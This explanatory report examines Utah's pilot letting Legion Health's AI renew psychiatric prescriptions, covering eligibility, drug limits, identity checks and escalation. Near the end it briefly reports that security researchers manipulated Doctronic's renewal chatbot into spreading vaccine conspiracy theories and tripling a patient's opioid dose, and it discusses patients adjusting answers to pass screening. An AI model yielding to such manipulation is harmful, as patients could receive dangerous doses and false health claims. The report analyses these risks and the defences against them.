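# Patient eligibility and medication limits in Legion Health's Utah AI refill pilot

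## What has Utah allowed Legion Health's AI to do?

Legion Health is an American company that runs an online psychiatric clinic. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the state of Utah that lets its artificial intelligence (AI) system renew certain psychiatric prescriptions, a task that Utah law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians. The system may renew prescriptions only for stable patients, only for a short list of drugs, mostly antidepressants, and only at the patient's current dose. As of 2 December 2026, the company had not yet launched the system but planned to do so by the end of the year.

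### Why a renewal needs a licence

Once a patient has used up the supply on a prescription, including any repeats the clinician allowed at the start, the pharmacist needs a new authorisation to dispense more. This is called a renewal when the drug and dose stay the same. Legion and the press mostly call it a refill, a word that pharmacists also use for the repeats already on the prescription. Renewals are frequent in psychiatry because antidepressants are usually maintenance medications, which people take for months or years to keep a condition under control.

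Utah's first agreement of this kind was with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews common primary-care drugs. The contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although titled a draft, it was signed in October 2025. In the attached proposal, Doctronic says that patients usually learn at the pharmacy that their prescription has expired, and the pharmacist has to chase the clinician's office. The clinician then often renews the prescription without contacting the patient, or after a standard set of questions. Doctronic has an obvious interest in making the work look routine, but its description explains why both it and Legion Health chose renewals as the first clinical job to give to software.

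Utah reserves prescribing decisions, even routine ones, for people with a licence, which software does not have. Physicians hold prescribing authority, and in recent years the state has extended it to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and psychologists. The first legal concern about AI renewal in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, is that a system that decides whether a patient should stay on a drug makes a clinical judgment and prescribes, and so practises medicine.

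Doctronic's contract shows which rules could otherwise block AI renewals. The Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses and disciplines clinicians in Utah, agreed not to enforce the state's unlawful conduct statute against the company for AI renewals, or a related rule on people without a proper licence. It also relaxed the rules on telehealth (remote care). Doctronic's AI must meet most of a telehealth provider's duties, but it need not, for instance, keep medical records and make them available to each patient. A fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes Legion's waiver more briefly, saying that the state sets aside specific enforcement actions over the use of AI to authorise telehealth renewals.

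According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which cover both Legion and Doctronic, every AI renewal goes to the pharmacy under the name and licence of a physician who oversees the system. The Office adds that the licensing standards for these professionals have not changed. This is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's contract, in which the Division also agrees not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is being its named prescriber. A patient could still sue the physician under those terms.

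### The waiver and its limits

The Utah Legislature created the Office of AI Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. The Office runs the AI Learning Laboratory, now more often called the AI Sandbox, in which companies try out products that existing rules would block while officials collect evidence on whether the rules should change. Its main tool is the regulatory mitigation agreement, which the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) defines as a contract that permits a company to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede" that use. The contract must set out the limits on use, the safeguards, the regulatory relief granted, what the company will tell consumers and what it will report to the state. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For Legion, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

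To enter the programme, a company has to show technical competence, enough money, a plan for monitoring risks, a trial of suitable size, and potential benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the known risks. It does not have to prove that the product is already safe. That makes sense because the programme exists to gather such proof, but it also makes the conditions in each contract especially important. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the current vetting, which consists of a short proposal, then a long one of 20 to 50 pages or more, review by outside clinical and technical experts, and a demonstration version that officials can test for failures.

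Under the Act, the Office may also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company acquires no right to stay in the programme. In April 2026, members of Utah's medical licensing board asked state officials to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), but noted that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

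The Act specifies that signing an agreement does not amount to state endorsement or approval of the product, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy repeats this in its material on Legion. But the heading on the Office's public page for the pilot, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, reads more like an advertisement, and a patient who saw only the heading could think the state endorses the product. By the Office's figures, most Utah counties have a shortage of mental health providers, and up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care. The Office hopes that automating simple renewals will get patients their drugs sooner and free clinicians for harder cases.

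The waiver binds only state regulators, so a patient harmed by a wrong renewal can sue as before. The Office of AI Policy lists further protections across its clinical pilots. Companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of service, and before enrolling any patients they must either insure themselves against the AI's mistakes or set aside funds to pay for them. Under the Act, the state is not responsible for losses that arise from a company's part in the programme, so patients would have to seek compensation from the company and its clinicians.

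Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. The Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reported in July that state and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The Office says its pilots do not change the FDA's authority over medical software. Legion therefore depends on the FDA choosing not to intervene, which Utah cannot guarantee.

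### What the AI may never do

Within the pilot, the AI can continue an existing treatment but not change it. It may not diagnose a condition, start a drug, switch a patient from one drug to another or change a dose, according to *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (TechRepublic, 2026), a news report that draws on the full agreement. *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform* (Pennic, 2026) adds that the AI may not cross-taper, which means lowering the dose of one drug step by step while raising the dose of its replacement. Under the Office's rules for all its renewal pilots, only a physician can change how often a patient takes a drug. The AI asks patients about their symptoms and side effects, then either renews the prescription as it stands or passes the request to a human clinician, a step known as escalation.

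### The company behind it

Three Princeton roommates run Legion Health: Yash Patel, the chief executive, who once analysed Medicare and Medicaid payment policy at the Congressional Budget Office; Daniel Wilson, the chief technology officer, formerly of Microsoft; and Arthur MacWaters, the president, formerly of the consultancy McKinsey. *Legion Health*, the company profile kept by its investor Y Combinator, lists it as founded in 2021, based in San Francisco and staffed by eleven people. The clinic has treated nearly 10,000 patients, all in Texas, according to Constantin (2026), *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*. It can do this with a small staff largely because its own software platform, Northstar, handles records, scheduling, insurance checks and dealings with pharmacies. The founders say they have automated 95% of administrative work. In December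 2026 the company announced $17 million in new investment, which took its total past $23 million.

Legion plans to go well beyond renewals. In a launch post on the Y Combinator site, the founders describe moving from a clinic where AI does the paperwork to "semi-autonomous care" under clinicians' supervision, and then to fully autonomous care in fields with clear boundaries. They place the Utah pilot at the middle stage. The same profile describes Legion as the first company with regulatory authorisation "to let AI prescribe psychiatric medications". Most readers would take "prescribe" to include choosing the drug, which the agreement forbids. Utah also granted something closer to a promise not to prosecute than to a licence.

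### From signature to launch

Utah and Legion Health signed the agreement in mid-March 2026. Legion publicised it before the end of the month; its launch post links to a *New York Post* article of 27 March. The state posted the agreement around the start of April. *Utah Approves AI Chatbot to Renew Psychiatric Medication Prescriptions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, dates the news to 3 April.

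At that point a launch seemed close. The founders wrote of "what we are launching now" and invited patients to join a waiting list. An undated, unsigned summary on a site called The Gentle Light gave the start date as "next month", probably April. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the tone of the founders' post. Eight months later, on 2 December, Constantin reported from the company's press release that Legion planned to start the pilot by the end of the year. Two days after that, Pennic described the pilot's rules in detail but gave no start date and no count of patients or renewals.

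The delay matters because the permission lasts only twelve months. Doctronic's year began on the day the last party signed, 24 October 2025, although its AI did not start renewing prescriptions until January. If Legion's contract counts the same way, its term runs out in mid-March 2027, and a launch on 31 December would leave about ten and a half weeks. The pilot can move to random sampling only after clinicians have checked the AI's first 1,250 requests, some before the renewal goes out and the rest afterwards. To reach that point by mid-March, Legion would have to handle close to 120 requests a week from the first day. It may have more time than this, because the Office of AI Policy also allows agreements to take effect on a set date after signing.

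Otherwise the company will need an extension. Under the Act, a participant must request one at least 30 days before its term ends. If the term ends in mid-March, Legion must apply by mid-February, about six weeks after a New Year's Eve launch. The Office also expects an annual report by the end of the eleventh month, again mid-February, covering the pilot's safety, its measured benefits and the case for any extension. Legion would therefore be requesting a second year with only six weeks' experience, which is hardly enough to learn much about drugs that people take for years.

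It is less clear how long Legion's pilot could be extended. Doctronic's contract allows one extension of up to twelve months. According to the Better Utah Institute, Governor Spencer Cox signed a bill revising the programme on 18 March, and the amended Act lets the Office grant two extensions. The changes took effect on 6 May, after Legion had signed its contract, so a third year might also require a change to that contract. The Utah Legislature's record of the bill, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), also gives an end date of 1 July 2027 for the sections on eligibility and extensions. This looks like a sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. If so, the programme itself could come up for renewal less than four months after Legion's first year ends.

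## Which patients may use it?

Legion's AI may renew a prescription only for a patient who meets six conditions. The patient must agree to use the system after learning that it is AI, live in Utah and be there at the time, and already have a prescription from a human. The patient must also be on a drug and dose that have not changed recently, have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year, and see a health care provider at least every six months.

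The exact terms are in the agreement, which Utah posted on its Department of Commerce site. The reference list in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) names the parties as the Office of AI Policy, the Division of Professional Licensing, Legion Health, Inc. and Legion Health PA, which is presumably the company's medical practice. Hart's *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs* (The Verge, April 2026) draws on the agreement itself and gives the fullest account of the patient conditions. TechRepublic, which also drew on the full text, adds the rule about location. Other outlets paraphrased the conditions and altered some of them.

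### Agreeing to use AI

Constantin reports that Legion must tell patients they are dealing with AI, and that patients must then opt in. The disclosure requirement adds little to existing law. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's 2024 AI act already requires disclosure when a person interacts with AI in a regulated occupation. The opt-in goes further, because it prevents Legion from making the AI the default and leaving patients to object.

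Patients who opt in still have the right to a human instead of the AI, and can ask for one at any point without giving a reason. The Office says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases to clinicians.

It is unclear from the reports whether a patient opts in once or at every renewal. In Utah's earlier pilot, patients receive the disclosure, patient agreement and terms of use before the renewal process begins, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*. If Legion asks only at sign-up, a patient who agreed while well could be renewing out of habit months later, with no new prompt to consider seeing a person instead.

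### Living in Utah and being there

The pilot covers only Utah residents who are physically in the state when they receive the service, according to the agreement as reported by TechRepublic. A Colorado resident visiting Utah therefore cannot use it, and a Utah resident cannot use it while away at university in Idaho. American states generally regulate medical care according to where the patient is, and Utah cannot relax Idaho's rules.

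Doctronic requires the pharmacy to be in Utah as well. Neither Hart nor TechRepublic mentions such a rule for Legion. A rule like this would matter to patients who live near the state line or get their drugs by mail from a pharmacy outside Utah.

Legion's clinic has so far treated patients only in Texas, so under the location rule few if any of its existing patients could join. Unless Legion first opens its ordinary clinic in Utah, nearly everyone who signs up will have a prescription from someone outside the company, so it matters whose prescriptions qualify.

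### Whose prescription counts

The AI may renew only a drug that a human has already prescribed, but published accounts differ on which prescribers qualify. According to Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds*, a human psychiatrist must have written the original prescription. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* refers to an existing treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist. Either version would exclude the many Americans who get their antidepressants from a family doctor.

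Health Tech World credits The Verge, but The Verge's article does not support the stricter rule. In Hart's summary of the agreement, the drugs must have "already been prescribed by a clinician". Hart mentions a psychiatrist only later, in a passage about Brent Kious, a University of Utah psychiatrist who doubts that the pilot will reach the people most in need of care. Hart remarks there that the service's intended users would need to already have a psychiatrist and a treatment plan. This seems to be a comment on who would benefit, and Hart does not attribute it to the agreement, but it may well be the source of the psychiatrist requirement.

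The state's wording varies too. In its answers about the renewal pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refers in one place to a prescription that a "licensed physician" ordered and in another to one that a "licensed clinician" wrote. Those answers cover Legion, Doctronic and a third company, August AI, so they may not reflect Legion's exact terms. The Office's earlier fact sheet on Legion refers only to "previously prescribed medications".

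"Clinician" is the most likely reading. Hart took the word from the agreement, and TechRepublic, working from the same text, doesn't mention a psychiatrist. This reading also fits the purpose of the pilot, which the state justifies by the shortage of mental health providers, because requiring a psychiatrist would exclude many of the residents affected by that shortage. Requiring a "physician" would exclude patients who see a psychiatric nurse practitioner or a physician assistant.

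A prescription shows only that someone once decided to treat the patient, while a treatment plan also suggests that someone is still following them. A patient whose psychiatrist retired last month, for example, has a prescription but may not have a plan. According to Hart's account of the agreement, the prescription is enough to start, and the rule on regular visits has to make up for the missing follow-up.

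Patients appear to remain eligible after the first AI renewal, even though their latest authorisation then comes from software. The agreement allows several refills between visits to a provider, which would make little sense unless the AI could renew a prescription it had renewed before. A human must still have made the original order for that drug at that dose.

### Being stable

The state describes the pilot as open to "stable patients" without elaborating. Hart reports that a recent change of dose or medication, or a psychiatric hospitalisation in the last year, rules a patient out.

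No published account gives a time period for "recent". Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate* uses the word, as Hart does, without defining it. The agreement may well be more precise, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the exclusions in its clinical pilots are written into each agreement "rather than left to anyone's judgment in the moment". If that holds for Legion, the agreement should give a period in weeks or months. If it does not, Legion still has to choose a cut-off, or a way of judging each case, before its software can apply the rule. A four-week window could admit people before a new antidepressant dose has taken full effect, while a six-month window would exclude many who are doing well.

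It is also unclear which changes count. Suppose a patient has taken the same dose of sertraline for years and started trazodone for sleep last month. Starting trazodone is a recent medication change, so Hart's wording is broad enough to block both renewals, even though the sertraline has not changed. Switching between two forms of the same drug raises a similar problem. Bupropion comes in one form usually taken twice a day and another taken once, and the Office treats a change of frequency as a decision for a physician. A patient who switched forms three weeks ago may therefore count as having had a recent change, even if the total daily dose is the same.

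Eligibility is even harder to determine for patients who stopped taking a drug on their own. Someone who quit an antidepressant two months ago and now wants it back still has a label showing the same drug and dose. Resuming after such a gap is closer to starting treatment than continuing it, and the AI is not allowed to start treatment. None of the reports mentions gaps in treatment, so the outcome would depend on whether the system asks about them.

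Hart and PYMNTS both report that a psychiatric hospitalisation within the past year disqualifies a patient. Fox News omits the time limit and says a hospitalisation "will disqualify you", which would bar anyone who had ever had one. Hart's version is more reliable because it comes from the agreement.

It is less clear what counts as a psychiatric hospitalisation. A night in an emergency department during a crisis may not involve admission, and patients in a day programme go home each evening. Someone who took an overdose might spend two days on an ordinary medical ward rather than in a psychiatric unit. They could truthfully report no psychiatric hospital stay, yet be at much higher risk than the rule is meant to allow. The AI asks about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but a patient who feels better by then might have nothing current to report.

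A patient who passes both tests of their history must also be well when requesting a refill. According to TechRepublic, the AI must hand the case to a human if it finds signs of suicidality, self-harm, mania or hypomania (a milder form of mania); severe side effects; worsening symptoms; or a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription. TechRepublic also lists "pregnancy-related status changes", while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists simply "pregnancy". Under TechRepublic's wording, a woman whose clinician already knows she is pregnant might be able to return to AI renewals, whereas under the Office's wording every request she makes during the pregnancy would go to a human.

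Hart reports that when a patient's answers fall outside the low-risk criteria, a clinician must review the case before any refill goes out, and can still approve it. But some requests will be refused, since Legion's monthly reports to the state must count denied renewals as well as accepted ones.

### Seeing a provider every six months

Patients must check in with a health care provider every ten refills or after six months, whichever comes first, according to Hart. For most people only the six-month limit will apply, because ten refills run out within six months (about 182 days) only if each lasts 18 days or less.

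| Supply per refill | Time covered by ten refills | Refills that fit into six months | Limit reached first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70 days | 26 | Ten refills |
| 14 days | 140 days | 13 | Ten refills |
| 30 days | 300 days | About 6 | Six months |
| 60 days | 600 days | About 3 | Six months |
| 90 days | 900 days | About 2 | Six months |

Doctronic's AI renews supplies of 30, 60 or 90 days, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. If Legion's AI does the same, the ten-refill limit will have no effect, because even patients on monthly supplies will reach six months before their tenth refill. This is true whether the agreement counts each AI renewal or each trip to the pharmacy as a refill. Clinicians sometimes give psychiatric patients only a week or two of tablets at a time, often to limit how much they could take in an overdose,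 but few such patients would count as low-risk.

The start date of the six months matters more. If they run from the patient's last visit, only patients who have seen a provider in the past six months can join. If they run from the first AI renewal, a patient who last saw a clinician a year ago could go eighteen months without a visit. The published accounts fit either reading. The second reading would also leave the rule untested during the pilot's first term, because with a launch at the end of December, no patient would reach six months until the end of June, well after the agreement's probable expiry in March.

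The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the visit can be in person or by telehealth, with a clinician licensed in Utah. The clinician need not be a psychiatrist or the original prescriber, and nothing in the Office's description prevents a Legion clinician from doing the visit by video. The Office says the limit applies to each medication separately, so a patient on two drugs may have two counts, though one visit could presumably satisfy both.

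The AI cannot lower the dose or end the treatment, so for a patient who has no problems, this visit may be the only time anyone considers whether the drug is still needed. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Hart that some patients do best staying on psychiatric drugs for years while others would benefit from reducing or stopping them. Kious worries that automation will add to an "epidemic of over-treatment". A visit every six months reasonably addresses that concern if the clinician reviews the prescription, but none of the accounts mentions a requirement to do so.

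The clinician may not know about the renewals. David Nau, a professor of pharmacy administration at Ohio Northern University, told Drug Topics that a patient's usual prescriber would not learn of a Doctronic renewal without looking for it. Unless Legion's agreement provides for notice, patients will have to tell the clinician themselves.

### Age and diagnosis

Legion's pilot seems likely to be limited to adults, but neither the state's summaries nor the news reports mention a minimum age. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does list an age limit for another company, Nolla Health, whose AI may treat acne but must block or hand over anyone under 18. The case for a limit is stronger with antidepressants, which carry a federal warning about suicidal thoughts in children, adolescents and young adults. If Legion did accept minors, the agreement would also have to specify whether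 the parent or the child opts in, which no account mentions.

There is no published list of excluded diagnoses. The drug list excludes some patients indirectly, because people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder often depend on medicines that the AI may not renew. But a person with bipolar disorder who takes an antidepressant as well as lithium, which the AI may not renew, might still get the antidepressant renewed. The antidepressant is on the list, and the mania check looks for present symptoms, which a well-treated patient would not have.

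Two of the Office's general rules might apply to such a patient. The Office says that its clinical pilots have excluded higher-risk categories needing continuous monitoring, and that the renewal systems must refer cases that exceed agreed complexity thresholds to a physician. The Office's summary does not give the terms that determine whether a diagnosis of bipolar disorder exceeds Legion's threshold.

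It is unclear whether patients with no psychiatric diagnosis may use the pilot. Doctors prescribe duloxetine for nerve pain and hydroxyzine for itching, and both drugs are on Legion's list. TechRepublic says the agreement covers "previously prescribed psychiatric medications", which could refer to the kind of drug or to the reason for taking it. Even if these patients are eligible, the AI would learn little about whether duloxetine still helps their pain by asking about their mood.

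### The rules applied to invented patients

The patients in these examples are invented. Each is an adult who lives in Utah, makes the request from there, opts in, takes a drug on the list and reports no warning signs.

A woman who has taken 100 mg of sertraline a day for two years and saw her clinician two months ago qualifies. On 30-day supplies, she could get about four renewals before her next visit if the six months run from her last visit, or about six if they run from her first AI renewal.

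A man has taken sertraline for two years, but his clinician increased the dose six weeks ago. He probably does not qualify, because six weeks is recent in ordinary speech and his clinician may still be judging whether the higher dose works. If the agreement defines a recent change as one within the past 30 days, the increase does not disqualify him, but if it uses three months, he has to wait about six more weeks.

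Patients who have been in a psychiatric hospital within the past year cannot use the system. A patient who spent a week there 11 months ago could become eligible in about a month. A patient whose week-long stay was 13 months ago meets the hospital condition, but she may still fail the other test of stability if a clinician has adjusted her drugs since. If a patient was admitted 13 months ago and discharged 11 months ago, part of his stay falls within the past year, so on the natural reading he is ineligible too, unless the agreement counts from the date of admission.

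A man who gets the SSRI escitalopram from his family doctor and has never seen a psychiatrist would qualify under Hart's reading of the agreement and under the state's "licensed physician" wording, but not under the versions in PYMNTS and Health Tech World. If a nurse practitioner had written the prescription, he would still qualify under the term "clinician" but not under "physician."

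## How does the system check that a patient qualifies?

To get a renewal from Legion's AI, a patient has to show an identity document, take a selfie and provide proof of the prescription, such as a photo of the pill bottle. Published accounts mention only the patient's own answers as evidence for most of the other conditions, including the rule on hospital stays and the questions about suicidal thoughts. This description relies on the state's summaries, the company, and journalists who read the agreement, because nobody has yet described a real request.

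### From request to decision

Each request begins with the disclosure that the patient is dealing with generative AI, and the patient has to opt in to continue.

The system next checks the patient's identity. Pennic describes this check as a government ID combined with a "biometric selfie", which normally means software compares the face in a new photo with the one on the document. This makes it hard to collect a relative's drugs, for example, but it does not show that the patient is in Utah at the time. For its own pilot, Doctronic's *Prescription refills* mentions "multi-layer geolocation", which presumably combines signals such as a phone's GPS and its internet address. Legion has to enforce a similar location rule, but no account explains how.

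The patient then proves that a prescription exists. Hart gives a photo of the label or pill bottle as an example. An American pharmacy label normally shows the patient's name, the drug, its strength, the directions and the date it was dispensed. The system can therefore compare the name with the ID and the drug with the formulary, the closed list of drugs it may renew.

Patients then answer medical questions about their symptoms, any side effects and whether the drug is working. They are also asked about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. Signs of mania are among the reasons for stopping a renewal, so the system must either include a question about them or infer them from what the patient writes, though Hart does not mention such a question.

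Legion has not published the questions its system asks patients. The system could use a fixed questionnaire, a free conversation or a mix of both. Researchers have measured how often the standard questionnaires miss people at risk. The error rate of a free conversation would depend on the AI model and could change whenever Legion updated the model.

If the answers raise no concern, the AI sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says on its page for the pilot that patients can request a refill "in minutes". The first 250 requests will take longer because a clinician must approve each one before it goes to the pharmacy.

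The pharmacist is the last person who can stop a renewal. According to Drug Topics, every AI renewal must carry a clear notice that it came from an automated system. The article mixes the terms of the Doctronic and Legion pilots, but it lists Legion's agreement among its sources. A pharmacist who has doubts after seeing the notice can ask for a human review.

### What sends a request to a clinician

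TechRepublic gives the longest list of escalation triggers from the agreement, and Pennic adds one more, a drug that has stopped working. Together they are:

- suicidal thoughts or signs of self-harm
- signs of mania or hypomania, such as unusual energy with very little sleep
- pregnancy, or a change in pregnancy status
- severe side effects
- worsening symptoms
- loss of efficacy, meaning that the drug no longer helps as it did
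- a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription
- a request for human review from the patient or the pharmacist

In their launch post on the Y Combinator site, Legion's founders say more broadly that anything "ambiguous, higher-risk, or out of scope" goes to a clinician. The state's summaries list fewer triggers than TechRepublic does, leaving out worsening symptoms and mismatches. This is probably because the summaries are short documents for the public, not because the sources disagree about the rules.

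Most of the medical triggers detect a change or a crisis, so some poor treatment could continue. For example, a patient might have been moderately depressed for two years on the same dose of citalopram. Her symptoms are not getting worse, and the drug never helped, so it has not become less effective. The system asks whether the medication works, but it could catch her case only if Legion treats "not very well" as a reason to escalate. Side effects such as weight gain or loss of sexual desire might also make a patient want to discuss other drugs without being severe enough to trigger a review.

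An escalated request goes to a Utah-licensed clinician, according to Pennic. It is unclear whether the clinician would speak to the patient or only read the answers. In Utah's other pilot, the chatbot transfers the patient to a doctor employed by Doctronic's telehealth service, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Legion also runs a clinic and could do the same. A conversation matters most for a patient who has just reported suicidal thoughts, because the clinician would need to ask about plans, means and who else is at home before deciding on the refill.

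### How quickly a clinician responds

According to the state's public page, any risk "triggers immediate review by a licensed clinician". TechRepublic reports that, under the agreement, urgent reviews are supposed to reach a provider's queue within "24 business hours". These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a case in a queue is still waiting for someone to open it.

An earlier fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy fits the agreement better, saying the AI will "immediately escalate the patient to a human clinician". Software can block a renewal and flag the case within seconds, even if nobody reads the flag until later. The public page may have misdescribed this immediate handover as an immediate review.

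The length of the wait also depends on how business hours are counted. Suppose a patient reports suicidal thoughts at 6 p.m. on a Friday. If the 24 business hours include nights but not weekends, the case must reach the queue by 6 p.m. on Monday. If they include only nine to five on weekdays, they span three working days, and the deadline is 5 p.m. on Wednesday. No account gives a deadline for the clinician to act once the case is in the queue.

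An outer limit of one to three working days is far too long for someone in danger, though Legion may respond much faster in practice. The state says that patients who do not pass the checks are "quickly connected to a clinician". A service like this one would normally show a patient in danger the number of a crisis line straight away, such as 988, the US national line, which answers calls and texts at all hours. None of the published accounts mentions whether Legion's system displays 988.

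A delay can also cause problems for patients who are not in danger. Someone who asks for a renewal on the day their tablets run out and reports a pregnancy could go several days without the drug. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and anxiety, and venlafaxine and paroxetine, both on Legion's list, are known for causing these symptoms.

### What a document can confirm

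The table sorts the conditions by the evidence that could support them. Legion's process already includes some of that evidence. The rest exists, but there is no account of Legion collecting it.

| Condition | Evidence Legion is known to collect | Evidence that could settle it | If Legion lacks that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is who they claim to be | Government ID and selfie | The same | Does not arise |
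| Agrees to use AI | The patient's opt-in | The same | Does not arise |
| Lives in Utah | Government ID, if it shows a current address | Proof of address | Patient's word |
| Is in Utah at the time | None reported | Device location | Patient's word |
| Has a prescription from a human | Proof such as a photo of the label | Pharmacy or clinic record | Photo alone |
| No recent change of drug or dose | The label, for the current drug and dose only | Dispensing history | Patient's word |
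| No psychiatric hospital stay in the past year | None reported | Medical record | Patient's word |
| Has seen a provider on schedule | None reported | Medical record or a note from the provider | Patient's word |
| Not pregnant | None reported | Test or medical record | Patient's word |
| No suicidal thoughts, mania or worsening symptoms | The patient's answers | A clinician's examination, in part | Patient's word |

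The documents are better evidence of the patient's identity and of the prescription's existence than of the patient's health. A label shows what a pharmacy dispensed on one day, but not whether the patient took the tablets or whether the dose was the same the month before. Two labels dated three months apart would be better evidence of a steady dose, but no account mentions that patients must send more than one.

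Patients can also easily get some of these facts wrong by honest mistake. For example, a patient may not remember whether a dose went up in August or October.

The prescription mismatch trigger shows that the system compares at least two pieces of information, perhaps the name on the label with the name on the ID, or the drug the patient typed in with the drug in the photo. These comparisons would catch a borrowed bottle or a misread label without any outside record, so the trigger does not prove that Legion checks one.

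### Pharmacy records and medical records

Two kinds of outside record could help. A dispensing record lists the drugs pharmacies have supplied to a patient, with doses and dates. A medical record holds what clinicians have written, including diagnoses, hospital stays and reasons for changing a drug.

Doctronic uses the first kind, checking a patient's prescription history through Surescripts, a national network that carries electronic prescriptions and medication histories. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told *The Salt Lake Tribune* that the network connects to about 95% of pharmacies, according to Healthesystems.

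It is not known whether Legion does the same. Hart, TechRepublic, Pennic and the state's summaries do not mention a pharmacy database. The founders' launch post comes closest, describing a safety review "grounded in medication and chart context". The founders also write that their clinic keeps records and prescriptions in a single data system. That would help with the clinic's existing patients, but they are all in Texas. A new patient in Utah would have no chart with Legion unless the company obtained one from another provider or opened one itself. The agreement may well require a database check that no summary mentions.

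A dispensing record would be especially useful for Legion's rule on recent changes. It would show if a patient's sertraline dose had risen from 50 mg to 100 mg last month, or if a patient had not collected any escitalopram since the spring. A first supply of lithium would suggest that a clinician had started treating the patient for bipolar disorder.

It would still miss a lot. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memorandum on whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' medical records from their usual providers. The memorandum calls the medical record a "clinical narrative" and the Surescripts history a "fill record". A fill record may lack, for example, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient who takes an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, according to the memorandum.

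That example could easily come up in Legion's pilot. Antidepressants can trigger mania in some people with bipolar disorder, so a clinician who diagnoses it may want to stop the SSRI or add another drug. Suppose a psychiatrist diagnoses a patient on Monday and tells him to stop taking fluoxetine, but on Thursday the patient asks the AI for a refill. His label is genuine, and his dispensing history shows two years on the same dose. If he feels well and does not mention the diagnosis, nothing in the reported checks would lead the system to stop the renewal.

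The memorandum also lists hospital discharge summaries, recent pregnancies, bad reactions to a drug, and notes showing that a clinician stopped or changed a prescription that still looks active at the pharmacy. Several of these relate directly to Legion's conditions, so even if Legion uses Surescripts, it would need a medical record to confirm that a patient has not been in a psychiatric hospital. The missing laboratory results the memorandum describes matter less, because Legion is not allowed to renew drugs that need new blood tests.

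The Office makes a fair argument that ordinary care often falls short of this standard too. Covering clinicians work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people whose earlier records they do not have. The memorandum concludes that Doctronic should encourage access to records without requiring it. But it acknowledges that a patient's history is most informative in long-term treatment. It also says that one dispensing check or one AI conversation cannot reliably capture some information, including "mood stability," which is the main thing a psychiatric service needs to find out.

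### Patients who change their answers

Brent Kious, the University of Utah psychiatrist, told Hart the screening could fail in several ways. The chatbot may not ask the right question. A patient may not recognise a side effect, or may answer wrongly. Some patients may give whatever answers they think will get them the refill sooner.

Kious accepted that much of psychiatry relies on what patients report, and that patients mislead human clinicians too. But he said clinicians usually have other information, including how patients present themselves and what they leave unsaid. He also said a chatbot may make it easier for patients to adjust their answers until they get the result they want.

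Patients can learn from the system's decisions how to pass its checks. A woman who reports occasional thoughts of self-harm, and then learns that her request has gone to a clinician, can work out which answer caused the delay. She might start again and answer no, or answer no the next month. Legion could prevent the immediate retry from working by keeping every answer and escalating any request in which a worrying one has disappeared. Published accounts do not show whether it does. Preventing a false answer the next month is much harder, because a truthful patient may also report thoughts of self-harm one month and none the next.

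In reply, Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, told Hart that all remote care carries risks and that no patient can get a renewal based on one self-reported answer alone. He pointed to the narrow limits on drugs and patients, the AI's safety screens, pharmacists' involvement and the option to escalate.

His reply is more convincing about the harm a false answer can do than about whether the system would notice one. A patient who lies about everything can still obtain only a listed drug that someone has already prescribed, at the same dose. But several answers from one patient who wants a refill are not independent of each other, and neither the ID nor the label shows whether the patient has suicidal thoughts. The pharmacist might notice something at the counter. David Nau, the pharmacy professor, told Drug Topics that pharmacists know all the drugs a patient is receiving and can assess whether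 treatment should continue. That is less true when the patient uses several pharmacies or has the drugs delivered.

According to Doctronic, clinicians currently often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. In those cases nobody asks about suicidal thoughts, whereas Legion's AI would. But a clinician who renews without asking often knows the patient, and can see the diagnosis and the last visit in the chart.

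Patients might also get past the checks by manipulating the chatbot. Hart reports that within weeks of Doctronic's launch, security researchers got its system to spread vaccine conspiracy theories and to triple a patient's opioid dose. The defence is to enforce the important rules with ordinary software outside the conversation. If that software compares each request with the drug list and the current dose, a patient cannot get an exception by persuading the chatbot. Legion has not explained which of its checks work this way.

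### How well do questions detect suicide risk?

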